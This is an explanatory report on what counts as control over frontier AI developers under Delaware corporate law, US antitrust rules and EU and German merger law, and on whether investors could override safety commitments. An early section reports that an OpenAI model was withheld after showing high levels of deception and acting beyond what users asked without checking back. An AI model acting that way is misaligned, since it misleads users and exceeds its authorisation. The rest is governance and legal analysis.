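# What counts as control over a frontier AI developer, and why it matters for safety commitments

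## Why does it matter who controls an AI developer?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They have promised, in varying detail, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to secure them, and to delay or withhold a model that proves too risky. How reliable such a promise is depends on who can reverse it. *Control* over a company is the power to determine its important decisions, while *influence* is only the power to affect them. An investor with billions of dollars in a developer almost always has some influence. Whether it has control is harder to say, and company law, antitrust law and the rules on foreign investment each define control differently.

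The sums at stake are now very large. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026); SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted confidential listing papers the same month without settling on a date.

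### One decision, traced through the company

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Cancelling a launch a few weeks ahead postpones revenue and gives competitors time. Milder precautions also cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. So someone will often have a financial reason to want such a decision reversed.

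OpenAI's rules for release decisions are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting by August 2026. Under the April 2025 version, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing, stronger safeguards, or different conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. They also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group.

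The board of directors is above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and demand information about it, and the board may reverse the decision or order a different one. So the board could stop a launch that the chief executive had approved, or order one that the chief executive had stopped.

The committee can use its separate power only to delay or halt a release. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, described an authority to delay a release until the committee's safety concerns are resolved. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI goes further, allowing the committee to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. To launch GPT-6.1 Astra over the committee's objection, the board would therefore first have to change the committee's membership or powers. OpenAI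 must give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to those powers.

Owning shares does not give someone the right to order a launch or a delay, but it may let them influence who sits on the board. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that, under the corporate filings, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

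### Shareholders, directors and managers

Most companies have a simpler arrangement than OpenAI's. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. The directors, acting together as a board, are legally responsible for the business. They hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. Managers decide the rest, usually including whether a product is ready to sell. A shareholder who dislikes a launch date can complain, sell the shares, or try to elect different directors.

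A share normally carries both a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can give some shares more votes than others. If a founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each and outside investors hold 90 shares with one vote each, the founder has a claim on 10% of the profits but casts 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. The outsiders have put up most of the money but cannot outvote the founder, even together. A *minority investor* holds less than half of a company's votes, whatever its share of the profits, so one of those outsiders could own most of the business by value and still be a minority investor.

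*Non-voting shares* take the separation further because they carry a claim on profits but no general vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes both this arrangement and its reverse. Anthropic's strategic business partners are the main holders of non-voting shares, while a trust and a company belonging to the co-founders have voting power but no claim on profits.

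Investors with few or no votes usually bargain for *protective provisions*, which are contractual vetoes over a short list of matters, such as a sale of the company or a change to the investor's own share rights. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar list. The operating company needs the Foundation's written consent to sell material assets, change its stated mission or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote for directors. Product launches are not on the list, and the Foundation's say over releases comes from the safety committee instead. When a news report mentions an investor's "veto rights", those rights may therefore let the investor block a merger but not get a model released.

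A *board observer* may attend board meetings and read the papers but has no vote. Investors often ask for such a seat. OpenAI's best-known observer, Zico Kolter, observes the operating company's board as chair of the safety committee and a member of the nonprofit's board, rather than for an investor. An observer cannot block a decision, but an investor's observer would probably hear of a planned delay well before the public did, while there was still time to argue against it.

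A company's legal form affects what its directors may consider. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both *public benefit corporations* (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This lets directors delay a model at shareholders' expense but does not require them to. OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security issues. On those issues, as the California Attorney General recorded, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests.

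A nonprofit, which has no shareholders of its own, can also control a company with a modest economic stake if its shares carry the right to choose the directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the operating company when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Microsoft held slightly more, roughly 27%, but appoints none of the directors.

### What a safety commitment consists of

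A *safety commitment* is a developer's promise about testing, securing, delaying or withholding a model, whether voluntary, contractual or required by law. Most voluntary commitments are in published safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's, which list the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

A framework works through release gates, which are conditions a model must meet before the company takes the next step with it. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model with "High" capability in a tracked area, such as cybersecurity or biology, needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if no one plans to release it. OpenAI first applied the Critical level on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that Astra, if given suitable tools and access,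 could discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step.

Legal duties are newer. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for a written safety framework, and OpenAI produced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy them. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The duty to comply rests on two operating companies, one American and one Irish, and none of it is assigned to shareholders.

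A few commitments also come from contracts, such as OpenAI's memorandum with California. The memorandum provides for a second contract, between the nonprofit and the operating company, that gives the safety committee an effective right of approval over safety matters.

Who can change these promises matters as much as who applies them. A proposed amendment to the *Preparedness Framework* follows the same procedure as a launch, going to the Safety Advisory Group for a recommendation and then to the chief executive. The chief executive, whom the framework constrains most, can therefore rewrite it, subject to the board. The framework already allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective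 than the other developer.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is somewhat harder to alter quietly. OpenAI's legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the nonprofit's safety committee and the Irish company's board for oversight. The company must publish these changes with its reasons within 30 days, but outsiders cannot block them. Anyone who wanted a model released could seek a lower threshold, which would attract less attention than an order to ignore a failed test.

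### Three routes to an override

There are three ways to *override* a safety decision, meaning to get it reversed: veto or command, replacing the decision-makers, and economic pressure. A hypothetical developer, Calder AI, can illustrate all three. Its managers have decided to hold back a model for six months because it failed a safety test, but its largest investor wants the model on sale now.

Years ago the investor negotiated a clause that bars Calder from departing from an agreed launch schedule without the investor's written consent. The investor now uses this veto, so the managers must launch the model or break the contract. A parent company that owned all of Calder could get the same result by ordering the launch.

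**Replacement of the decision-makers.** There is no such clause, but the investor and two allied funds together hold 55% of the votes. They vote out three of Calder's five directors. The new board dismisses the chief executive and appoints one who favours an early launch, though no investor has given an order about the model.

**Economic pressure.** The investor has no votes and no veto, but Calder is short of cash, and the next $2 billion of funding is due in March at the investor's discretion. The investor tells the chief executive that it will pay once the model is on sale. The board can still refuse, but Calder may then be unable to pay for its computing. A large customer could apply similar pressure, as could a *compute supplier*, a company that provides the chips or data centres a developer uses to train and run its models.

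The first two routes depend on legal rights, so an outsider who can read the charter, contracts and voting records can usually work out whether someone could use them. Economic pressure is much harder to see because it requires no formal power, the threat may never be written down, and managers who expect it may drop a planned delay before anyone objects. The absence of overrides in the public record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that safety decisions are free from such pressure.

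### Why the law defines control at all

Control matters in company law because a person who has it can use the company to benefit themselves at the other shareholders' expense, for instance by buying its assets cheaply. Courts need to identify who has control before they can hold that person to stricter duties. Antitrust authorities examine control because two companies may stop competing once one can direct the other. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body, reviews foreign stakes in American businesses for national security risks, including the risk that a foreign investor could direct a sensitive business or gain access to its technology.

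None of these bodies of law exists to protect safety commitments, so their tests of control were designed for other purposes. Findings made under them are still useful because the people who make them have access to contracts that the public rarely sees. But Calder's investor with no votes might not count as having control under company law and still get the launch it wants. A founder with an outright majority passes every test and may be the person most determined to hold the model back.

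In OpenAI's case, charity law has come closer to addressing this subject. California's Attorney General supervises charitable assets and used that authority to get the safety committee's powers written into a signed agreement. The Attorney General could do this only because a nonprofit controlled the company.

The table shows who held the votes at the main developers in December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the commercial business after restructuring. The Anthropic entry follows the share structure in the company's October prospectus. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are less certain and give no exact percentages, because they rest on the founders' long-standing positions, not on filings from late 2026.

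| Developer | Who holds the votes |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors; a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove some |
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors; the co-founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns it; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about half of Alphabet's votes |
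| Meta | Founder Mark Zuckerberg has a majority |
| xAI | SpaceX owns it; Elon Musk has a majority of SpaceX's votes |

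## How does corporate law decide who controls a company?

The operating companies of OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines who can make which decisions within them. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute gives the board authority to manage the company's business, or to direct the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A shareholder therefore cannot order or cancel a model release, however large its stake. The Court of Chancery, which tries Delaware's company disputes, stressed in *West Palm Beach Firefighters Pension* (2024) that the board keeps this authority even when one shareholder controls the company. In a wholly owned subsidiary, this limit on the shareholder's power is mostly formal, because the directors are expected to serve the parent company.

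Besides electing the directors, shareholders vote on charter amendments, mergers, dissolution and, under section 271, the sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets. They can reject a merger or charter amendment, but only the board can propose one. They can usually amend the bylaws, the company's internal rules, without the board.

For a safety decision, the vote on directors matters most. Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. A majority holder can often do this by written consent, without a meeting. Companies can limit this power. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can remove them only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. If one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

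### When a minority holder counts as a controller

A shareholder with more than half the votes automatically counts as a controller. Most disputes are about shareholders with fewer votes. In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch and wanted to buy the rest. It had chosen five of the eleven directors, and it could block any merger because Lynch required an 80% shareholder vote, according to Lexplug's *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems, Inc*. A committee of independent directors rejected three offers from Alcatel, then accepted the fourth after hearing that Alcatel was ready to make an unfriendly bid.

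The Delaware Supreme Court held that Alcatel controlled Lynch because other directors had earlier given way to Alcatel due to its position as a shareholder, not because they agreed with it. As a controller, Alcatel had to prove that the merger was fair. It did so when the case went back to the lower court, according to Quimbee's *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Sys., Inc. (Lynch II)*, and the merger stood.

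*KKR Financial* (2014) involved the opposite combination, very few shares and a great deal of contractual power. The private equity firm KKR owned less than 1% of KKR Financial, a finance company, but a KKR subsidiary ran the business day to day under a management contract that was expensive to end. When KKR bought the company, shareholders argued that the contract had given it control. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because KKR could not dictate how the directors voted on the sale, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2015. The precedent weakens the argument that a developer's dependence on one investor's data centres amounts to legal control, because KKR's contract covered the entire running of the business and still did not meet the test.

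Delaware courts ruled three times in a suit over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity without deciding whether Elon Musk, who owned about 22% of Tesla, controlled it. Tesla shareholders had challenged the purchase because Musk was also chairman and the largest shareholder of SolarCity, a solar energy company. In 2018 the Court of Chancery let the suit proceed because the facts alleged made it conceivable that Musk controlled Tesla. After a trial, it ruled in 2022 that the purchase was fair even if Musk was a controller, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 2023.

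In a later case, about a Tesla pay plan worth up to $55.8 billion to Musk, the head of the Court of Chancery did decide whether Musk controlled the company. McCormick (2024), in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al*, distinguished *general control*, over the company's affairs as a whole, from *transaction-specific control*, over a particular decision. McCormick found that Musk had the second kind and cancelled the plan. Besides holding a 21.9% stake, Musk was Tesla's founder, chairman and chief executive, had close ties to several directors, and set the timetable for approving the plan. The directors who were supposed to bargain with Musk testified that they had seen the process as cooperative.

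The opinion also explains that a stake well below half can give its holder a great deal of influence because many shareholders do not vote. If holders of 80% of the shares vote, a 40% holder can win alone, and a 21.9% holder needs only about a third of the other votes cast.

On appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay plan and awarded only nominal damages, because Musk had worked for six years to earn the pay and nobody could undo that work (*In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, 2025). The justices had "varying views" on liability and did not decide whether Musk controlled Tesla. Delaware's highest court has therefore not endorsed the best-known finding that a 22% holder controlled a company.

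Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, had a bigger stake than Musk and won in court. He held 28.4% of Oracle when it bought the software company NetSuite in 2016, according to Young Conaway's *Delaware Corporate Updates* (2025), and was also a substantial shareholder in NetSuite. The trial court found that Ellison had not controlled the purchase, because a special committee of directors had handled it properly. The Supreme Court affirmed in January 2025 and said that control by a minority holder is "not presumed", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms High Bar for Proving Control*. The court asked whether Ellison had actually used influence over the deal, since the ability to do so was not enough to establish control.

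Courts have given contracts more weight in some other rulings. The table lists four that McCormick cited. In three of them, the court was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so the plaintiffs had to plausibly allege control but did not have to prove it.

| Case | Stake | Other sources of power | Ruling on control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Pattern Energy* (2021) | Just over 10% | Consent rights, which the holder threatened to use | Conceivable; suit continued |
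| *Cox Communications* (2006) | 17.1%, two holders together | Two of five board nominations, influence over revenue, possible vetoes | Conceivable; suit continued |
| *Skye Mineral* (2020) | 28.07%, a group | Power to block fundraising and drive the company into bankruptcy | Conceivable; suit continued |
| *Loral* (2008) | 35.9% | Power to block strategic plans; a major creditor | Proved at trial |

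These cases are not fully consistent, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2026) sorts them into two schools. In functional decisions, courts add up every source of influence over the business, including contracts, and accept that a small stake may be enough. In formal decisions, they look for power over the board equivalent to a majority owner's, give little weight to anything but shares, and in practice treat one third of the votes as the minimum. The functional approach is older, at least in federal law. According to an earlier post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), the US Supreme Court refused in two 1930s decisions to rule out control below one third, and treated financial dependence and contract rights as possible sources of control.

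### The definition since March 2025

Delaware's legislature chose the formal approach. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), signed in March 2025, rewrote section 144 of the corporation statute and defined a *controlling stockholder* as a person who, together with affiliates and associates, meets at least one of these tests:

1. The person owns or controls a majority of the votes in the election of directors.
2. The person has the right, by contract or otherwise, to get nominees of their own choosing elected to a majority of the board.
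3. The person has at least one third of the votes and the power to exercise managerial authority over the business, and through these has power equivalent to a majority holder's.

Under the board-based test, control depends on a majority of the directors' votes, since some directors may have more votes than others. It is the relevant test for bodies such as OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust. Several holders can also form a *control group* if an agreement or understanding between them jointly gives them the power a single controller would have. No one else counts as a controlling stockholder under the section.

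Musk at 21.9% and Ellison at 28.4% would both fall below the one-third threshold. Alcatel would meet it, but a court would still have to find that it had managerial authority over Lynch. The definition also has no category for control over a single transaction. Pollman and Will (2025) had traced that idea through a chain of Court of Chancery decisions citing one another, and argued that Delaware should drop it.

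Some law professors argue that the case-law test for control survives outside section 144, because the statutory definition applies "for purposes of this section". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls that claim "jaw-dropping". Section 144 also provides that no one outside the definition shall be deemed a controlling stockholder, which makes the professors' reading harder to defend, though a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker (June 2026) still sets out the two definitions side by side.

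### What a controller owes, and to whom

A controller owes *fiduciary duties* to the company and its other shareholders. Above all, it must not use its power to enrich itself at their expense. Directors owe such duties whether or not the company has a controller. Courts normally defer to a board's informed decision under the business judgment rule. But if a controller is on both sides of a deal, or gains something from it that other shareholders do not, the traditional test is *entire fairness*, under which the court examines the process and the price, and the defendants usually have to prove that both were fair.

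SB 21 made that test much easier to avoid. A company can now protect most deals with a controller by getting approval from either a committee of at least two disinterested directors, with the power to negotiate and reject the deal, or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. A deal that squeezes out the other shareholders and takes the company private needs both approvals, unless it is fair anyway. At a listed company, the law presumes that a director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules. Nomination by the interested party does not by itself show that a director is interested.

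A shareholder of Clearway Energy challenged these protections under Delaware's constitution, arguing that they removed part of the Court of Chancery's power and eliminated claims that had already arisen. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). A controller that follows the procedure is now safe from both damages and a court order undoing the deal (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*).

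None of this obliges a controller to keep a safety promise. Suppose a majority holder replaces the board and the new directors release a model that the old ones had withheld. The holder may profit from a higher share price along with every other shareholder, so there is no conflicted deal to review. The people the model might harm are mostly not shareholders, and the controller owes them nothing under these rules. If the holder also received an exclusive licence to sell the model, a court could examine whether the licence terms were fair to the company, but it would consider the test results only so far as they affected that fairness.

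Corporate law protects a safety duty in legislation slightly more than a voluntary promise. Section 144 shields controllers from damages for carelessness, but not for knowingly violating the law. A controller that knowingly pushed a developer into breaking California's frontier AI statute could not rely on that shield, although any claim under these rules would still belong to the company or its shareholders.

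### Power by contract

An investor can also bargain for power over a company without acquiring the votes. Ken Moelis, founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, had an agreement with the bank requiring his approval for a long list of board decisions. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down much of it. The court reasoned that a company could limit its board this way in its charter, but not in a separate contract that took away a significant part of the board's authority.

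The legislature responded the same year by adding section 122(18), which appears in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*. A company may now sign a contract with a current or future shareholder that does any of the following:

- forbids the company to take specified actions
- requires the consent of the shareholder, or of someone else, before the company takes them
- commits the company, or other people, to take specified actions or refrain from them

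As worded, the section does not limit such agreements to mergers or share issues, so one could require a developer to get an investor's consent before postponing a launch or tightening its safety framework. The launch-schedule clause in the Calder AI example is an agreement of this kind, and it would let the investor override the developer by veto or command without holding a board seat.

The investor has to give something in return for these contractual rights, though the board decides how much, and a promise to invest could be enough. A clause is also unenforceable if it contradicts the charter, or if it would be illegal in the charter. But a clause does not contradict the charter just because the charter gives the board power over the same subject. So a charter stating only that the board decides on releases would not invalidate an investor's veto. A charter that prohibited any release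 without a safety committee's approval probably would make a contractual promise to launch without that approval unenforceable. A developer's safety commitments are therefore more likely to survive a hard negotiation with investors if they are in the charter.

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 *Moelis* decision because the shareholder had sued too late, about nine years after the agreement was signed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) explains that the disputed terms were at most voidable, meaning that they stood unless someone challenged them in time. The justices did not decide whether the terms had been valid, and section 122(18) did not apply to a case already pending. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), Cooley expects the ruling to make similar challenges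 harder. An agreement from a developer's early years could be hard for outside shareholders to challenge years later.

Section 122(18) lets a company give an investor with 20% of the votes a contractual veto over launch delays. Although that investor can block a delay, under section 144 it is not a controlling stockholder and owes none of a controller's duties unless it can also choose most of the board or belongs to a control group.

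### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Public benefit corporations follow the same rules on boards, votes and controllers as other corporations, but the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* adds some requirements. Under section 362, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit for the company to promote. Section 365 requires directors to balance that benefit with the interests of shareholders and others.

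The balancing duty is easy to satisfy. Directors meet it if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless their decision was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that held back a model for six months after a failed safety test would almost certainly meet it, and a board that read the same results and released the model might too. Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to members of the public on account of those people's interest in the public benefit. A director's shareholding does not automatically count as a conflict, even if a launch would make the shares more valuable.

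Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%, so a small fund could qualify. At an unlisted developer worth $500 billion, shareholders would need $10 billion of stock, which rules out nearly everyone except large investors and early employees. Anthropic's shares now trade on the Nasdaq, as CBS News reported, so its directors are considerably easier to sue on this ground than those of a private developer. Because the section counts shares rather than votes, holders of non-voting stock also seem to qualify.

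An investor could also use section 367 to complain that the board had delayed a profitable model for too long, because shareholders' financial interests are part of the balance the board must strike. That suit would probably fail, for the same reason that a suit over a hasty release would.

### A 30% holder with a supply contract

The example of Calder AI illustrates how much SB 21 changed. Suppose that Northgate, an invented cloud company, has 30% of Calder's votes and has named two of its seven directors. Northgate also supplies almost all of Calder's computing, under a contract that lets it cut capacity with 90 days' notice. Calder is withholding a model because of safety concerns. Northgate offers five years of cheaper computing if Calder launches the model this quarter and gives Northgate the exclusive right to resell it. The board accepts, and a small shareholder sues.

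Before SB 21, the court would have weighed Northgate's sources of power together. Northgate held a larger stake than Musk or Ellison, needed just over a fifth of the other votes to win an election at 80% turnout, and could have crippled Calder by cutting off its computing. Going by *Cox* and *Skye Mineral*, the suit would probably have survived a motion to dismiss. *KKR Financial* and *Oracle* would have made it harder to win at trial, where the result would have depended on how the other five directors behaved. Northgate would have been a powerful supplier if they bargained seriously and could have refused, but a controller if they gave in because they feared losing the computing or their board seats. If it was a controller, the deal would have had to be proved fair.

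Under SB 21, Northgate is not a controlling stockholder because it has less than one third of the votes and cannot choose most of the directors. The supply contract cannot make it one. The shareholder can still sue the directors, but approval by a majority of informed, disinterested directors acting in good faith would normally protect them.

At 34%, Northgate would cross the voting threshold, but it would still need managerial authority to count as a controller, and the ability to switch off a company's servers is not obviously authority to manage it. Northgate would run a greater risk of being treated as a controller if it agreed to vote with a chief executive who held another 10%, because the two might then be a control group.

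The launch goes ahead under either version of the law. The older rules gave the shareholder a better chance of damages, or of undoing the resale contract, but these remedies usually came long after the event. In *Tornetta*, more than five years passed between the complaint and the trial court's judgment.

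## How does antitrust law decide?

In antitrust law, a finding of control mostly determines whether a competition authority can review an investment, and several authorities review stakes well below a majority. American filing rules set the threshold for control at half of a company's votes, while in Britain and Germany an ability to influence the company's commercial decisions can be enough for review. Because their tests differ, the EU, German and British authorities described Microsoft's position at OpenAI in different terms.

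### The American filing rule

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR) requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large acquisitions, and normally to wait 30 days before completing them. Its rules define control by numerical thresholds. Under 16 CFR 801.1(b), as quoted by the FTC, a person controls a corporation by holding at least 50% of its voting securities or by having the contractual power to name at least half of its directors. A person controls a partnership, or another entity without voting securities, by having a right to at least half of its profits, or to at least half of its assets if it dissolves.

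Two parties can therefore control the same organisation. In one of the rule's examples, which the legal website Chan Robles reproduces, a charitable foundation and a university each appoint three of a nonprofit hospital's six directors, so both control it. In another, one partner controls a partnership because it is entitled to 50% of the profits, and a second also has control because it is entitled to 75% of the assets on dissolution. The power to manage the partnership is irrelevant. OpenAI ran its commercial business through a partnership and then a limited liability company between 2019 and 2025, so a right to half the profits would have given an investor control for filing purposes, even though the nonprofit made the decisions.

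Where separate classes of shares elect separate directors, the rules weight each class by the share of board seats it fills. Suppose Class A elects three of five directors and Class B elects two. An investor with 10% of Class A and all of Class B has (10% × 3/5) + (100% × 2/5) = 46% of the voting securities, which is short of control. With 20% of Class A, the investor would have 52%, and therefore control. Contractual rights to name directors can also make up for a shortfall in votes. In an informal opinion, FTC staff (1999) agreed that a man with a third of the votes and the right to name a third of the directors had control.

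Running a company's business does not count as control under antitrust law. One letter to the FTC argued that a 20% shareholder fell outside the definition despite its substantial control over the company's operations. Another letter described two shareholders who each named two of a company's five directors and had to agree on the fifth. On a literal reading, neither controls the company, because each can name only 40% of the board on its own and can only veto candidates for the last seat.

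Whether someone buying voting shares must file depends first on the value of the holding, not on control in this sense. The minimum was $133.9 million in 2026, which is less than 0.03% of a developer worth $500 billion. Control determines whose holdings are counted together and whether a stake in a partnership or limited liability company needs a filing.

Under the HSR rules, an investor can buy shares that carry no vote for directors without filing, whatever the price. An investor who buys notes or shares that could later convert into voting stock doesn't have to file until converting them. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic through non-voting shares or notes convertible into them, and the rules exempt such investments even when they run to billions of dollars.

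An investor with votes can also avoid filing if it holds no more than 10% of the voting shares and bought them solely for investment, which the rules define as having no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions. In 2016 the activist fund ValueAct paid $11 million to settle a case over its shares in two oil-services companies, Halliburton and Baker Hughes. It had claimed the exemption while planning to influence their merger. A fund that bought 5% of a developer's votes to press for faster launches could not honestly claim the exemption either, and a competitor of the developer would have difficulty claiming it whatever its plans.

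### Stakes below control, and shared directors

The filing rules determine only which deals the agencies hear about in advance. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, forbids a company from acquiring "any part" of another's stock if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. It sets no minimum stake and does not require that the buyer gain control.

The Supreme Court applied section 7 to a minority holding in *United States v. du Pont* (1957). Du Pont, a chemical company, owned 23% of General Motors and also sold it paints and fabrics. The Court found that the shareholding had helped du Pont win that business ahead of other suppliers, and held that this violated the section. It allowed the suit even though the government brought it about thirty years after du Pont bought the shares. A cloud company that invests in a developer and supplies its computing is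 in a fairly similar position, although du Pont's shares carried votes.

Section 7 can still apply to an investor that gives up its votes. Dairy Farmers of America, a cooperative, owned half of each of two competing dairies and had given up its votes in one of them. In 2005 a federal appeals court let the government's case continue, because an acquisition can reduce competition even if the buyer has no control. According to the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a minority investor may reduce competition by influencing the company, competing less hard because it shares the company's profits, or learning the company's commercial secrets. The agencies have not brought a section 7 case over the cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic, though the FTC has studied those partnerships.

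Section 8 of the same Act bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The government need not prove that the overlap did harm, but companies with very small competing sales are exempt. The usual remedy is resignation. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in August 2009 while the FTC was examining the overlap. The agencies also apply the section when an investor sends different people to the boards of two competitors, which could affect a venture fund with stakes in several AI developers.

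Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop their own models, so their executives would run a legal risk by joining the board of OpenAI or Anthropic. Section 8 makes it harder for these investors to influence a safety decision from inside the boardroom. It is unclear whether section 8 covers board observers, since its text mentions only directors and officers. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department nevertheless argued, in a filing in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, that competitors should not be able to get around section 8 by using observers. Courts have not settled the question. Microsoft had the right to an observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit from December 2023 until July 2024, when it gave up that right, according to *Open and shut?*, an article by the London law firm Macfarlanes.

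### Decisive influence in the European Union

The European Commission can review a deal under the EU Merger Regulation only if control of a business changes on a lasting basis. Article 3 defines control as the possibility of exercising *decisive influence* over the business, through shares, contracts or any other means. The Commission does not have to prove that the investor has used this influence, whereas the shareholders in Delaware's Oracle case had to.

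The Commission's 2008 guidance on jurisdiction describes two main ways for a minority holder to gain decisive influence. One is low turnout at shareholders' meetings. If only 60% of votes are usually cast, a holder with 31% can win every ordinary vote and has sole control. The other is a veto over strategic decisions, in particular the budget, the business plan and the appointment of senior management. An investor with such a veto cannot impose its own plan, but managers need its agreement on these decisions. Ordinary protective provisions, such as a veto over a charter change or a liquidation, do not confer control.

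Some vetoes matter only in certain industries. Under the guidance, for example, a veto over new product lines can help establish control in markets with a lot of innovation. This is the closest EU merger law comes to covering model releases. The investor with a veto over the launch schedule in the Calder AI example might well meet the test, especially if it could also block the budget.

Commercial dependence can also contribute to control, but only in exceptional cases. One example in the guidance is a very important long-term supply agreement, or credit from a supplier, combined with a structural link such as a shareholding. A developer that simply bought all its computing from one company would not be under that company's control.

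The Commission dropped its merger review of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI after concluding that Microsoft had not gained control. Margrethe Vestager, then its head of competition policy, announced this in June 2024, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), a policy brief by Commission staff, called the conclusion preliminary. The Commission had considered the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 and Microsoft's new observer seat, and still found no control "on a lasting basis".

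Those last words limit what the conclusion can show about overrides. An investor might force a company to reverse one decision during a crisis and then have no special power over the next. That would not be a change of control under Article 3, but the decision could be the one that matters for a safety commitment.

Vestager still had concerns about the partnership. She warned that such deals should not become a "disguise" for controlling influence, the Associated Press reported. The Commission turned from merger law to the rules on anti-competitive agreements and asked rivals about the exclusivity clauses in Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI, according to Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024).

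### Competitively significant influence in Germany

German merger law has a lower threshold for review than EU law. Buying 25% of a company's capital or votes is enough to make a deal reviewable in principle, so a large block of non-voting shares can count. Below 25%, the German competition authority can still act if the investor gains *competitively significant influence*, which does not require control.

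The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, applied this test to Microsoft and OpenAI in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*. It assumed that Microsoft had gained such influence as early as 2019, when it invested $1 billion, or in 2021 at the latest. But Microsoft had no duty to notify the deal. The relevant rule, which depends on a transaction's value, applies only if the target has substantial activities in Germany, and OpenAI had none until 2023. Microsoft invested billions more that January, but the authority found that this had not deepened the existing link in a way that mattered to competition.

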